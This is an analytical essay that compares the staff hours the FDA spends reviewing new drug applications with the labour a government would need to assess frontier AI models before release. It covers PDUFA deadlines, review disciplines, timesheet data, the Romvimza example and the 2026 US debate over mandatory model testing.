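# FDA drug reviewers per application as a yardstick for assessing frontier AI models

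## Why compare drug review with the assessment of AI models?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug in the United States. Physicians, chemists, statisticians and other specialists on its staff study the company's evidence, and the agency records how much staff time the work takes. No US agency has a standing duty to approve a frontier AI model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its day, before the developer releases it. Since 2016, lawyers, researchers and some AI executives have argued that one should, and many of them have used the FDA as a template. A government that followed their advice would have to hire reviewers. The number it needed would depend on whether assessing each model release took as much expert labour as reviewing a new drug, which the proposals mostly leave open.

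### What the FDA decides, and how fees buy deadlines

A company that wants to sell a drug files a new drug application (NDA) with the FDA, or a biologics license application (BLA) for a biological product such as a vaccine. According to the FDA's *New Drug Application (NDA)*, reviewers must decide from the file whether the drug is safe and effective in its proposed use, with benefits that outweigh its risks; whether the label is appropriate; and whether the company's manufacturing methods preserve the drug's identity, strength, quality and purity. Congress required proof of safety in 1938, after an elixir of sulfanilamide poisoned more than a hundred people, and proof of effectiveness in 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects (AI Now Institute, *Lessons from the FDA for AI*, 2024).

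The agency's work on a drug starts well before the NDA. Federal law bars companies from shipping an unapproved drug across state lines, so a company that wants to run human trials first files an investigational new drug application (IND), formally a request for an exemption from that ban. Under the rules in the FDA's *Drug Development and Review Definitions*, staff have 30 days to examine the initial filing and can halt a trial, then or later, if they see unreasonable risk to the people in it. The company adds trial plans, amendments and safety reports to the IND as the work proceeds. After approval, it files supplements, which are requests to change the product's uses, label or manufacture. Any figure for "hours per drug" therefore depends on how much of the work before and after the NDA it includes.

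Agencies count labour in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is the work of one person employed full time for a year. In the US government, that is 2,080 paid hours, which include leave and training, so fewer hours go to review.

Drug companies have paid part of the cost of FDA drug review since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA), which Congress renews every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates a commitment letter with industry that sets review deadlines, called goal dates. The agency may collect the fees only if Congress keeps its own funding above a baseline, which the American Action Forum, a policy institute, describes as a guard against fees replacing taxpayers' money. The deadline is ten months for a standard application and six for a priority one. For a new molecular entity (NME), a drug whose active ingredient the FDA has not approved before, a two-month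 filing period is added, so the deadlines are twelve and eight months from receipt, according to Citeline's *User Fee Goal Dates*.

In practice the FDA keeps fairly close to this timetable. Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year* gives a median of 11.7 months for novel drugs approved in 2024, and in fiscal year 2025 the FDA met or exceeded eight of its ten review goals. The agency has to act by the goal date but doesn't have to approve the drug, and preliminary figures show that 68 percent of the standard applications filed in fiscal 2024 were approved in the first round of review. The FDA must also report the cost of the review process and the number of FTEs it used to Congress each year, so outsiders can try to calculate the labour per application.

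### Testing a model and approving a model

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe frontier systems as general-purpose, expensive to develop, open to misuse, and a source of risk to whole systems as well as to individual users. Evaluating such a model before release means finding out what it can do and how it behaves while the developer can still hold it back. Testers may measure whether it can find and exploit software vulnerabilities or give real help to someone planning a biological attack. They may also "red-team" it by deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour. Developers do much of this testing themselves, but the premarket evaluation that matters for staffing is an assessment that someone other than the developer must finish before release.

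A government that can test an AI model but cannot block it has only part of FDA-style regulation. Carpenter, a Harvard scholar who has written a history of the FDA's power, and Ezell define approval regulation as requiring a firm to run tests and then using the resulting data to decide whether the firm may proceed. The veto gives the regulator leverage over the testing, because a firm that needs approval has reason to run the trials the regulator wants and to run them properly.

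### How the proposal developed

Andrew Tutt, then a lawyer at the US Justice Department writing in a personal capacity, published an early version of this argument as a blog post, *An FDA For Algorithms* (2016), and expanded it into a law review article of the same name (2017). He began with machine-learning failures that the systems' makers could not fully explain. Engineers at IBM could not say for certain why their quiz-playing program Watson had answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities, and Tesla could not determine why its Autopilot had missed a tractor-trailer in a fatal crash. Tutt reasoned that lawsuits and prosecutions after the event will not control such errors if the makers cannot predict or explain them. He wanted a federal agency to approve certain complex and dangerous algorithms before sale, once their makers had shown that they were safe and effective for their intended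 use and had taken satisfactory measures against misuse. The agency would also set standards and require disclosure, but approval would be its strictest power.

Tutt was writing about products with a specific purpose, such as a driving system. By 2023, people were applying the idea to general-purpose models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked Congress for an FDA-like regime. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, opponents whom AI Now quotes, called licensing a recipe for "technological stagnation".

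The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made the fullest case for requiring approval of AI models themselves in *Safe before sale* (2023). The institute interviewed 20 experts and studied how the FDA handles Class III medical devices, the agency's highest risk category. It judged foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other companies build products, to be at least as complex as those devices and more novel. It recommended a premarket approval gate for the models, including third-party audits, and a further gate for high-risk applications. It also conceded that the FDA mostly assesses a product in a narrow context, which a general-purpose model does not have, and that regulators in a new field rely on industry for expertise.

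AI Now drew nearly the opposite conclusion about where approval should be required. In its view, the FDA's method transfers best to finished applications, where someone can say what the product is for and check whether it works. Nobody can list a base model's possible harms in advance, and AI Now thought financial regulation, with its methods for systemic risk, was a better guide for those models. It took no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency. Where approval is required affects the labour involved, because approving base models would mean a few open-ended reviews, while approving applications would mean many reviews of narrower products.

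Carpenter and Ezell examined the conditions that approval regulation needs to work. The FDA can identify the thing it regulates, usually a molecule. It knows which firms are developing drugs and can see that trials are taking place. Its reviewers also know most of what can go wrong and have established measures for harms such as liver damage. Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly. Companies alter models after training and embed them in new software, so it is hard to say when a new product exists. Some possible harms may not have occurred to anyone yet. A thief can also steal and use an unreleased model, whereas a failed drug mostly goes unused. Carpenter and Ezell do not claim that these obstacles are permanent. For a staffing estimate, the most awkward obstacle is deciding what counts as a product, because hours per application mean little until somebody defines an application.

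### Proposals and opponents in 2026

The idea became prominent again in US politics after April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order under which developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to test their most powerful models before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Under its terms, the order cannot be read as authorising mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting", and binding rules would have to come from Congress, as reported in Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

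Two leading developers asked for more than the president's executive order, under which companies submit models voluntarily. OpenAI called for mandatory pre-release testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that already tests models under voluntary agreements with the main US labs. According to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, that position probably mixes real safety concern with business interest, since compulsory review would favour large, well-funded firms. A week later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail mandatory tests. Turan (2026) reports in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* that Amodei compared AI to drugs, cars and airplanes, but chose the Federal Aviation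 Administration as the example to follow.

Later events gave both sides evidence for their arguments. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting them down for everyone, and public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) took the episode as proof that the government was already intervening without a standard process, and proposed a statutory AI security review agency. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the voluntary scheme had in effect become licensing, with no published requirements that a company could meet. At the end of July the White House was reportedly close to a final framework, but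 *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed the review process and the definition of a frontier model among the open questions.

Other proposals borrow from other regulators. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies publish a common hazard scale and that independent examiners work inside the companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. Staffing would then depend more on the number of developers than on the number of releases. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an autumn opinion piece in Common Dreams, goes further and asks Congress to enact licensing, independent testing and a power to halt before AI companies sell shares to the public. It argues that insurance and compensation work only for harms that someone can pay for afterwards.

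The opposition includes much of the industry, libertarian groups and, for most of the year, the White House. David Sacks, an investor and adviser to Trump, lobbied against the earlier draft and welcomed the cut to 30 days because labs could comply without delaying a launch. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* quotes him as saying that the order should cover only models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not each new version number. Trump worried about the US lead over China. CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models* reports the White House's statement that overseeing all new models would chill speech and innovation. It also reports that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary approach but objected to the discretion it left with the director of the National Security Agency.

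The states have not filled the gap with approval schemes. California, New York and Illinois built their frontier laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, written on 2 November, the day before the midterm elections, Lorica (2026) expected stronger federal proposals to get a more serious hearing if Democrats won a chamber of Congress. He is sceptical and would rather apply existing law sector by sector. He asked the advocates who decides whether a model is safe enough, a question that also bears on staffing.

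### People, time and expertise

People discussing an "FDA for AI" tend to conflate how many people work on an application, how long a decision takes, and how expert the reviewers are, though these can vary independently.

The argument over 90 or 30 days was about elapsed time, as are PDUFA's goal dates. Neither measures the amount of work. If 20 evaluators spent a 30-day window working only on one model, they would put in roughly 3,400 paid hours, or about 1.6 FTEs. Two evaluators working for ten months would put in about the same number of hours, but the longer wait would matter a great deal to a developer waiting to launch.

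Advocates have mostly cited staff numbers for whole agencies. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted an AI regulator with funding at least comparable to that of other safety regulators, and cited Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, with over 1,000 staff, and its Office for Nuclear Regulation, with around 700. Carpenter and Ezell noted that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. These totals show the scale of serious oversight, but we can't calculate a workload per product from them unless we know how many products each agency handles and what else its staff do.

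Expertise is the hardest of the three to count, and may be the scarcest. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the labs that build them, and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Ball similarly complained that he knew of nobody in the administration with frontier AI experience. An agency without such specialists could fill every post and meet every deadline but still miss a danger they would have caught.

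The comparison with drugs is therefore primarily between the reviewer time the FDA spends on an application and the time a model release would need. Sacks's distinction between a step-change and a new version number roughly matches the FDA's distinction between an original application and a supplement. Anyone comparing the two kinds of review has to decide whether a given release is more like an original application or a supplement.

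## Who reviews a new drug application, and what do they do?

The FDA gives its fullest review to an original application for a new molecular entity, so that is the sensible place to start counting reviewers. A convenient example is Romvimza (vimseltinib), which treats a tumour that grows in the lining of joints. The FDA approved it on 14 February 2025 after a priority review, according to the agency's *NDA and BLA Approvals*.

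Deciphera Pharmaceuticals, the drug's developer, had to supply the evidence. According to the FDA, researchers in the main trial randomly assigned 83 patients to vimseltinib and 40 to a placebo for 24 weeks. Independent radiologists who did not know which treatment each patient had received judged whether the tumours had responded. They found a response in 40 percent of the vimseltinib group and in none of the placebo group.

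The FDA did not run this trial and rarely runs any trial of a drug it is reviewing. Its reviewers receive the company's trial plans, reports and datasets, and check whether the evidence supports what the company wants to claim. They often re-analyse the data on individual patients instead of accepting the company's calculations. This is demanding, but it is much less work than running the trial. Anyone comparing FDA reviewers with AI evaluators has to allow for that difference, because an evaluator who designs and runs tests on a model is doing part of what the drug company does.

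### Before the review clock starts

The review team usually knows a drug well by the time the application arrives. Staff have overseen the human trials under the IND, and the company may have asked for a special protocol assessment, in which the FDA says within 45 days whether a major trial's design is adequate. The agency also strongly encourages companies to meet the team at least two months before applying, under its current commitment letter, *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*.

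At that meeting the two sides agree on what a complete application will contain. The company may send a few minor pieces up to 30 days late, such as the newest data on how well the drug keeps in storage, but not the full report of a main trial. Meetings of this and other kinds are a large part of the programme. Companies made almost 5,200 meeting requests in fiscal 2025 and filed 157 original applications that year, according to FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025*.

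The FDA then has 60 days to decide whether to accept the application for review. The team holds its first meeting in this period, and reviewers check whether each part is complete enough to assess, not whether the drug works. If there are serious gaps, the agency can refuse to file the application. Its drug center's policy distinguishes these gaps from "filing review issues", which are substantive concerns about an accepted application. The FDA sends those concerns to the company by day 74, along with a planned timetable and a preliminary view on whether to consult outside experts.

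A company that disagrees with a refusal can insist on a review, but the FDA will then not hold the usual mid-cycle and late-cycle discussions with it, and generally will not look at amendments or ask for missing information. The company therefore has a strong reason to submit a complete file the first time, which saves reviewers from assembling the evidence themselves.

### What each discipline contributes

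Each discipline has a primary reviewer, who reads the relevant part of the application and writes an assessment. A team leader or supervisor then does a secondary review. A cross-discipline team leader, often a senior physician, combines the findings from each discipline.

| Discipline | What the reviewer receives | What the reviewer produces |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical | Trial protocols, study reports, patient data and records of side effects | A judgement on whether the benefits outweigh the risks for the intended patients |
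| Statistics | Analysis plans and trial datasets | A check of the company's results, often with new analyses, and an opinion on how well they hold up |
| Clinical pharmacology | Studies of how the body absorbs, breaks down and clears the drug | Advice on the dose, on interactions with other drugs and on patients who need a different dose |
| Toxicology | Laboratory and animal studies | An assessment of possible harms to people, including cancer and harm during pregnancy |
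| Product quality | Details of ingredients, manufacturing, testing and storage | An opinion on whether the company can make the drug consistently, and on its shelf life |
| Drug safety | Safety findings, the proposed brand name, packaging and plans for controlling risks | Advice on medication errors, and on monitoring and further studies after approval |
| Project management | The company's submissions and the reviewers' questions | A timetable, meeting records and letters to the company |

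The vimseltinib trial shows why one expert would not be enough. The result leaves little doubt that the drug shrinks some tumours, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the response rate ran from 29 to 51 percent. With 83 patients on the drug, reclassifying one patient would move the rate by about 1.2 percentage points. A statistician would therefore want to know how the company counted patients who dropped out or missed a scan.

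A clinical reviewer would ask whether patients whose tumours shrank could move more easily or had less pain, and whether that was worth the side effects. A clinical pharmacologist would ask whether 30 mg twice a week was the right dose. None of these specialists could safely answer for the others, so a shortage in one discipline can delay an application even if reviewers in the others have time.

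The specialists come from several offices. Statisticians and clinical pharmacologists belong to the Office of Translational Sciences, according to FDA's *2025 OTS Annual Report*, and epidemiologists work in the Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology. The team for an application is therefore temporary, and its members answer to different managers and have other products to review.

Until recently, each discipline documented its work in a separate review, or in its own section of a joint one. The FDA found that these documents were repetitive and did little to help disciplines work together. Reviewers also asked for support so they could spend more time thinking about safety and efficacy and less on formatting. The FDA responded with the Integrated Review, a single document organized around the main scientific issues, as its *New Drugs Regulatory Program Modernization* describes.

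The new document has an executive summary, an interdisciplinary assessment and appendices. To support it, the FDA introduced roles for a clinical data scientist, who helps with the data analysis, and a medical editor. The team also meets more often. Slides from 2021 from DIA, an association for people who work in drug development, show a schedule with an early meeting to identify the main benefits and risks, followed by joint assessment meetings whose number depends on the application. The change may save reviewers time on writing, but it also adds people and meetings, so the net effect on labour isn't obvious.

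### The middle and late stages

Throughout the review, the team sends the company requests for information. At an internal mid-cycle meeting, reviewers report their findings so far and revise their plans. In older guidance, which predates today's clock for novel drugs, the FDA called for this meeting by the end of month five for a standard application and month three for a priority one. It also expected the team to brief the official who would sign the decision, so that the official would already be familiar with the application by then.

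Within about two weeks of the meeting, the project manager and other team members call the company to describe any significant problems, major safety concerns and further studies that the FDA may require. The two sides then hold a late-cycle meeting, usually face to face, to discuss the remaining deficiencies and whether the company can fix them in time. The FDA intends to finish the primary and secondary reviews before this meeting, so for a standard application without an advisory committee, the reviewers should have completed most of their written work about three months before the deadline.

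The commitment letter sets the main dates for new molecular entities and original BLAs. Months in the table run from the day the FDA receives the application.

| Step | Priority review | Standard review |
|---|---|---|
| Filing decision | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| Letter on filing issues and planned timetable | Day 74 | Day 74 |
| Late-cycle meeting, if there is no advisory committee | By month 6 | By month 9 |
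| Inspections complete | By month 6 | By month 10 |
| Advisory committee, if the FDA holds one | At least 6 weeks before the goal date | At least 2 months before the goal date |
| Notice of studies the company must do after approval | At least 6 weeks before the goal date | At least 8 weeks before the goal date |
| Goal date | Month 8 | Month 12 |

For other NDAs, both goal dates fall two months earlier.

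Inspectors work alongside the reviewers. They may visit hospitals that took part in the trials, laboratories that ran the animal studies and factories that will make the drug. They aim to leave the company two months at the end of the review to address whatever they find. If the company left a factory off its list and the FDA needs to inspect it, the agency can extend the goal date by three months. A major amendment, such as a new report on a safety study, can also add three months, but the FDA may grant only one such extension in each round of review.

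For some applications, the FDA convenes an advisory committee of outside experts, who discuss the evidence in public and advise the agency. The FDA holds its late-cycle meeting with the company at least 12 days before the committee meets, so that the company knows the reviewers' main concerns in advance. A staffing estimate can easily overlook the outside experts, who supply judgement that the FDA would otherwise have to find among its own employees or do without.

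FDA leaders have considered using these committees less. BioPharm International (2025) reports that George Tidmarsh, then head of the drug center, regarded them as redundant and time-consuming. Critics replied that the public would lose a chance to comment before a decision. The agency is also trying to speed up its work with AI, according to the same article. Its tools include Elsa, a generative AI tool for reviewing trial protocols, and newer agents that can help with premarket reviews. If these tools work well, older figures for hours per application will overstate the time a future review takes. The article does not report how much time they have saved.

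Meanwhile the team negotiates the label, which tells doctors who should take the drug, at what dose and with what warnings. The label has to reflect every discipline's conclusions, so specialists may still be working on it after finishing their own assessments. Reviewers also check that the brand name does not look or sound too much like another drug's. The FDA aims to finish 90 percent of these checks within 90 days for names that companies propose during an application.

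### Approval or a complete response

The signatory authority, a senior official with delegated power to act for the agency, makes the decision. This official, the division director, and the clinical reviewer or cross-discipline team leader all contribute to the executive summary of the Integrated Review. The drug center's "Equal Voice" policy is meant to ensure that the FDA hears staff at every level before it decides, but staff don't vote on the decision.

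If the application passes, the FDA approves the drug and its label. If it doesn't, the agency sends a complete response letter listing the deficiencies that prevented approval. The drug center issued 19 of these letters for 18 novel drugs in 2025, according to the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation*. The FDA began publishing complete response letters in September that year.

A complete response letter often leads to more work for the same reviewers. In a March 2026 letter, the FDA (2026) told a company to include a safety update in its reply. The update had to cover every study of the drug, regardless of disease or dose, and explain any significant change in the safety findings. The company also had to resubmit its proposed brand name. The reviewers would therefore have new evidence to read as well as the company's answers to their objections.

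The FDA has two months to act on a minor resubmission and six months on a larger one. In fiscal 2024 it received 53 resubmissions of original applications, compared with 129 new ones. An estimate of labour per drug that counts only the first round will leave out the work on resubmissions. A company can also appeal a decision to more senior officials, who aim to answer within 30 days.

### How reliably the FDA meets its deadlines

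The FDA commits to act by the goal date on 90 percent of the applications in each category. For new molecular entities and original BLAs filed in fiscal 2024, it met that date for 38 of 40 priority applications and 27 of 29 standard ones. Four more standard applications were still pending within their deadlines on 30 September 2025. Including original applications for drugs that were not new molecular entities brings the total to 120 out of 125, or 96 percent.

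For applications filed in fiscal 2024, the preliminary first-round approval rate was 76 percent for priority reviews and 68 percent for standard ones. The previous year's report, FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2024*, lists corresponding rates of 77 and 56 percent for fiscal 2023. The rate for standard applications had been between 50 and 56 percent for four years, so the rise to 68 is large. We can't tell from the percentages alone whether companies sent better applications or the FDA changed how it judged them.

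In fiscal 2025, the estimated median time from receipt to first approval was 8.0 months for priority applications and 12.0 months for standard ones. Both match the goal dates for novel drugs. I don't think they measure how long the scientific work takes, because a team with a firm deadline and many other duties has little reason to finish early.

The median for standard applications was 15.0 months in fiscal 2023. The FDA attributes the increase partly to a larger share of novel drugs that year, many of which had three-month extensions. For a drug that needs more than one round of review, the total also includes the time the company spends preparing its reply.

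An FDA pilot scheme can shorten the wait for a decision on a new use of an approved drug. The company sends most of its data, including the complete datasets, about two months before the final study reports. Reviewers start on the data straight away, but the official clock starts only when the final reports arrive. The agency then aims to act at least a month before the goal date. This reduces the recorded review time, although the reviewers may spend just as many hours on the application.

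### Counting the people behind one approval

After approving a novel drug, the FDA publishes a package of its review documents, with the names of many of the staff who worked on them. Counting these names is not a reliable way to measure the size of the team, as one document from the Romvimza package, in FDA's *Other Review(s)* (2025), shows.

The document is a 12-page drug safety memo from 11 February 2025, three days before the approval. It concerns ARIA, a system the FDA uses to look for signs of harm from drugs already on the market. The staff had to decide whether ARIA could provide enough information about vimseltinib's risks, or whether the company might have to do another study. The names at the top can be grouped as follows.

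| Role on the drug safety memo | People |
|---|---|
| Primary reviewer | 1 |
| Team lead | 1 |
| Associate director | 1 |
| Sub-office director | 1 |
| Total | 4 |

All four are from drug safety, and the memo deals with one question within that discipline. If each of the six scientific disciplines in the earlier table supplied a reviewer and a team leader, that would make 12 people. A project manager, a cross-discipline team leader and a signatory would bring the total to 15, and the two more senior officials on the ARIA memo would bring it to 17. This is an illustration, not a count of the Romvimza team, and one person may fill two of the roles.

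The 17 people don't all work full time for the eight months of a priority review. If they did, they would put in more than 11 FTEs. The primary reviewer may spend weeks on an assessment that a director reads in an afternoon. If the ARIA memo took its reviewer 80 hours and each of the other three people two hours, the total would be 86 hours, or about 4 percent of one FTE.

Reviewers also work on other products. The FDA's fiscal 2024 review totals covered 3,691 submissions, and about 3 percent of them (125) were original applications that the agency had acted on or whose deadlines had passed. Most of the others were manufacturing supplements, many far smaller than an original application. The totals exclude oversight of human trials and monitoring of drugs after approval, which many of the same specialists also do.

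A list of names can also omit inspectors, data specialists and administrative staff, who may do essential work without being listed as review authors. To find out how much labour an application takes, we need the hours recorded by everyone who worked on it, including people not named in the package.

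## How many hours of expert work does one application take?

Congress requires the FDA to report how many staff hours it spends reviewing each type of application. According to the FDA, an application for a new molecular entity or a biological product took an average of 7,849 hours in the three years to September 2025, while other original applications averaged 2,922 hours. At 2,080 paid hours per full-time equivalent (FTE), those averages come to 3.8 and 1.4 FTEs.

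These totals are small when divided among the people involved. The illustrative team for Romvimza has 17 people. If they shared 7,849 hours equally, each would work on the application for about 460 hours, or eleven and a half full-time weeks, which is about a third of the time allowed for a priority review. A real team would not share the hours equally.

The FDA divides the total hours over three years by the number of applications submitted in those years. The two earliest rows below come from the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2023*.

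| Three years ending in fiscal | New molecular entities and BLAs | Other original applications |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6,256 hours | 2,651 hours |
| 2023 | 7,386 hours | 2,434 hours |
| 2024 | 7,718 hours | 2,869 hours |
| 2025 | 7,849 hours | 2,922 hours |

The agency also prints a "total" of 10,771 hours for 2025, but this is the sum of the two averages, not the time one application takes. Weighting the averages by the number of applications of each kind gives about 5,300 hours per application.

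The second column covers a wide mix of applications. Some are for modest changes to familiar drugs, such as Baxter's ready-mixed vasopressin in salt solution, while others are for major products, such as Gilead's Yeztugo, which prevents HIV infection. Yeztugo's two applications, one for an injection and one for a tablet, fell outside the novel group because the FDA had already approved its active ingredient, lenacapavir, as Sunlenca. The average of 2,922 hours doesn't show how wide the range is. The ready-mixed vasopressin probably took far fewer hours, and the Yeztugo injection may have taken more.

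### How staff record their hours

The hours come from employees' timesheets. Eastern Research Group, a contractor the FDA hired to examine how it forecasts its workload, describes the timesheet system in *Evaluation of FDA Resource Capacity Planning for PDUFA, BsUFA and GDUFA* (2025). (BsUFA is the equivalent fee law for biosimilars, which closely resemble existing biological drugs, and GDUFA is the one for generics.) Staff use software called Insight Time Reporting, which sorts their time by office and type of submission. They must record each day's activities by the end of the two-week pay period.

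Everyone in the drug and biologics centers must do this, and so must staff in the device center and the inspections office. In the Commissioner's Office, only 61 of about 2,400 FTEs have to, so the FDA uses average costs to estimate how much of that office's work is for the drug programme.

FDA staff used to fill in timesheets for only two weeks each quarter, so the agency estimated the year's work from eight weeks of data. It modernised its time reporting between 2018 and 2021 and now collects data all year. Some of the fiscal 2020 figures may therefore be less reliable than later figures.

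The records are fairly detailed. By October 2022, the system had about 10,600 active users across the three fee programmes, more than 470,000 timesheets and over 13.5 million entries. That averages 29 entries per timesheet, or about three for each working day. The software rejects more than 24 hours of activity or 10 hours of leave in a day, and staff check the entries for wrong codes. People who are late with their timesheets get reminders every Tuesday and Thursday.

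Eastern Research Group judged the data accurate and found that at least 95 percent of staff complete their timesheets on time, though some offices fall short. It recommended that the FDA keep encouraging people to enter their time daily, which private industry generally regards as best practice. The automatic checks can catch impossible daily entries, but they would miss the error if a reviewer filled in two weeks from memory and credited ten hours to the wrong submission. Such errors may partly cancel out across thousands of employees, but they would matter more in a figure for a single drug.

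### From timesheets to an average

The FDA divides its staff's time into three types. Direct review work concerns a particular submission or a meeting with a company. Indirect review work, such as writing guidance and policy, supports the programme as a whole. Internal support covers leave, training and administration. Direct review hours include only the first type, while whole-programme hours include all three.

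Eastern Research Group lists direct hours by type of work for the FDA's drug center (CDER) and biologics center (CBER). The FDA separately counts the submissions it received. The results below combine the two for fiscal 2020 to 2024.

| Direct review work | Hours | Share of direct hours | Submissions | Hours per submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseeing human trials (INDs) | 7,298,763 | 47% | – | – |
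| Original applications | 3,706,778 | 24% | 746 | 4,969 |
| Meetings with companies | 1,126,719 | 7% | – | – |
| Manufacturing supplements | 1,094,639 | 7% | 14,800 | 74 |
| Efficacy supplements | 1,015,762 | 7% | 1,370 | 741 |
| Labeling supplements | 699,609 | 5% | – | – |
| Annual reports, follow-up studies and risk programmes | 570,167 | 4% | – | – |
| Total | 15,512,437 | 100% | – | – |

An original application therefore took about 5,000 direct hours on average, or 2.4 FTEs. This is well below 7,849 hours because it combines two groups that the FDA reports separately. Of the 746 applications, 378 were for new molecular entities or biological products and 368 were not.

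The two sources agree closely once the calculation allows for this mix. In fiscal 2022 to 2024, companies filed 214 applications in the first group and 201 in the second. Multiplying those numbers by the FDA's averages for the period, 7,718 and 2,869 hours, gives 2.23 million hours. The contractor's tables show 2.24 million for the same years, a difference of about 0.4 percent. The two figures are as close for the three years ending in 2023, and within 1.5 percent of each other for those ending in 2022. The FDA's published averages therefore appear to count only the direct hours that the two centers spend on original applications.

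The contractor's tables also help explain why the average for novel products rose by 1,130 hours between the 2022 and 2023 rows of the first table. The 2023 row replaces fiscal 2020 with fiscal 2023. Staff spent about 110,000 more hours on original applications in 2023 than in 2020, and the biologics center accounted for 77,000 of them. The biologics center's hours on original applications had doubled in one year, from 76,465 to 152,968. The FDA gave no reason, but its approvals that year included vaccines against respiratory syncytial virus and several gene therapies, so unusually demanding products may partly explain the increase. The number of novel products in the three-year count also fell, from 240 to 222, which raised the average further.

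The FDA may receive an application in September and do nearly all the work on it in the next fiscal year. Dividing each year's hours by that year's filings gives results from 4,280 hours per application in fiscal 2021, when companies filed 175, to 5,859 in fiscal 2024, when they filed 129. Some of that increase may be real, but when many applications arrive in one year, some of the work on them is counted in the next, which lowers the first year's average and raises the second's.

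Averaging over several years removes most of this problem. For fiscal 2021 to 2024, the calculation gives 5,063 hours per application. Assuming instead that all the work came a year after filing, and so dividing the same hours by the previous year's filings, gives 4,841. Both results are close to the estimate of roughly 5,000 hours.

Applications that need several rounds of review are harder to account for. Braeburn applied in fiscal 2017 to sell Brixadi, an injection for opioid addiction, and won approval in fiscal 2023 after five rounds. The FDA had the application for 29.7 months, and the company spent another 40.2 months preparing its replies. The application counts only once, among the 2017 filings, but much of the work on it came in later years.

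The contractor's heading for this work, "NDAs/351(a) BLA Originals", leaves it unclear whether the hours include resubmissions. The FDA received 314 resubmitted applications between 2020 and 2024. If the total includes their hours, 5,000 hours is the average for an application over all its rounds, and each round took about 3,500. If their hours are counted elsewhere, 5,000 hours covers only the first round, and the average number of hours needed to reach a decision is higher.

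The averages also leave out inspectors, who work in a separate office. In fiscal 2025, the FDA assigned about 128 FTEs from its pharmaceutical inspection staff to the prescription drug programme. Even if they had spent all their time on the 157 original applications filed that year, they would have added only about 1,700 paid hours to each. The actual figure is smaller because inspectors also visit factories that make drugs already on sale.

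### Trials, meetings and supplements

Most direct review work happens outside original applications. Overseeing human trials took 7.3 million hours over the five years, about twice as many as reviewing original applications. Eastern Research Group counts a company's IND as active if the FDA has received a document for it in the past 18 months, so staff may follow a drug for years before anyone applies to sell it.

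Dividing the trial hours by 746 gives about 9,800 hours per original application. This includes time spent on the many experimental drugs that fail before reaching an application and on trials of new uses for drugs already on sale, so it isn't the time spent overseeing the trials of a typical approved drug. The FDA still has to staff the oversight of all these trials, because it can't know in advance which ones will lead to an application.

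This work also prepares reviewers for the application. Without it, the FDA would save the trial hours but would probably need more than 5,000 hours to review the application.

The FDA spent 222,844 hours on meetings with companies in fiscal 2024. Companies made almost 5,200 meeting requests in fiscal 2025. If they made about as many in 2024, each request took about 43 hours on average, including preparation and any written reply. The FDA answers some requests in writing and declines others, so a face-to-face meeting with a full team of specialists probably takes longer than that.

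The hours needed to review a supplement depend on what the company wants to change. An efficacy supplement, usually a request to add a new use, averaged about 740 hours, roughly a seventh of the time for an original application. Reviewers may have to assess a new clinical trial, but they already have an approved manufacturing process, earlier safety findings and a label to work from.

A manufacturing supplement took an average of about 74 hours to review, or just under two weeks of one person's time. Companies filed 20 of these for every original application, but the FDA spent less than a third as many hours on all the supplements as on the originals. The average combines changes that need approval before the company can make them with changes that don't, so a change that needs prior approval may well take longer.

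The number of decisions an agency makes is therefore a poor measure of its workload. A hundred manufacturing supplements would need about 7,400 direct hours, slightly fewer than one application for a typical novel drug needs.

### From review hours to staff

Reviewing a novel product takes more than 3.8 people, because that figure counts only direct hours and leaves out indirect work and internal support.

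Between fiscal 2020 and 2024, the two centers recorded 41 million hours of work on the prescription drug programme. Direct review made up 38 percent of those hours, so the centers paid for about 2.6 hours of staff time for each hour of direct review. If original applications account for a proportional share of the other hours, the average one took about 13,100 paid hours, or 6.3 FTEs. Using the latest average for a new molecular entity or biological product, the total is about 20,700 paid hours, or 10 FTEs.

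That assumption is crude, because the other 62 percent includes scientific research and policy work as well as leave, and some of it would continue if companies filed fewer applications. The direct share also varies by center. In fiscal 2020 it was 42 percent at the drug center and 32 percent at the biologics center, but by 2024 the gap had narrowed to 38 and 36 percent. Even so, anyone estimating how many people to hire, for drugs or for AI models, should start from paid hours rather than direct hours.

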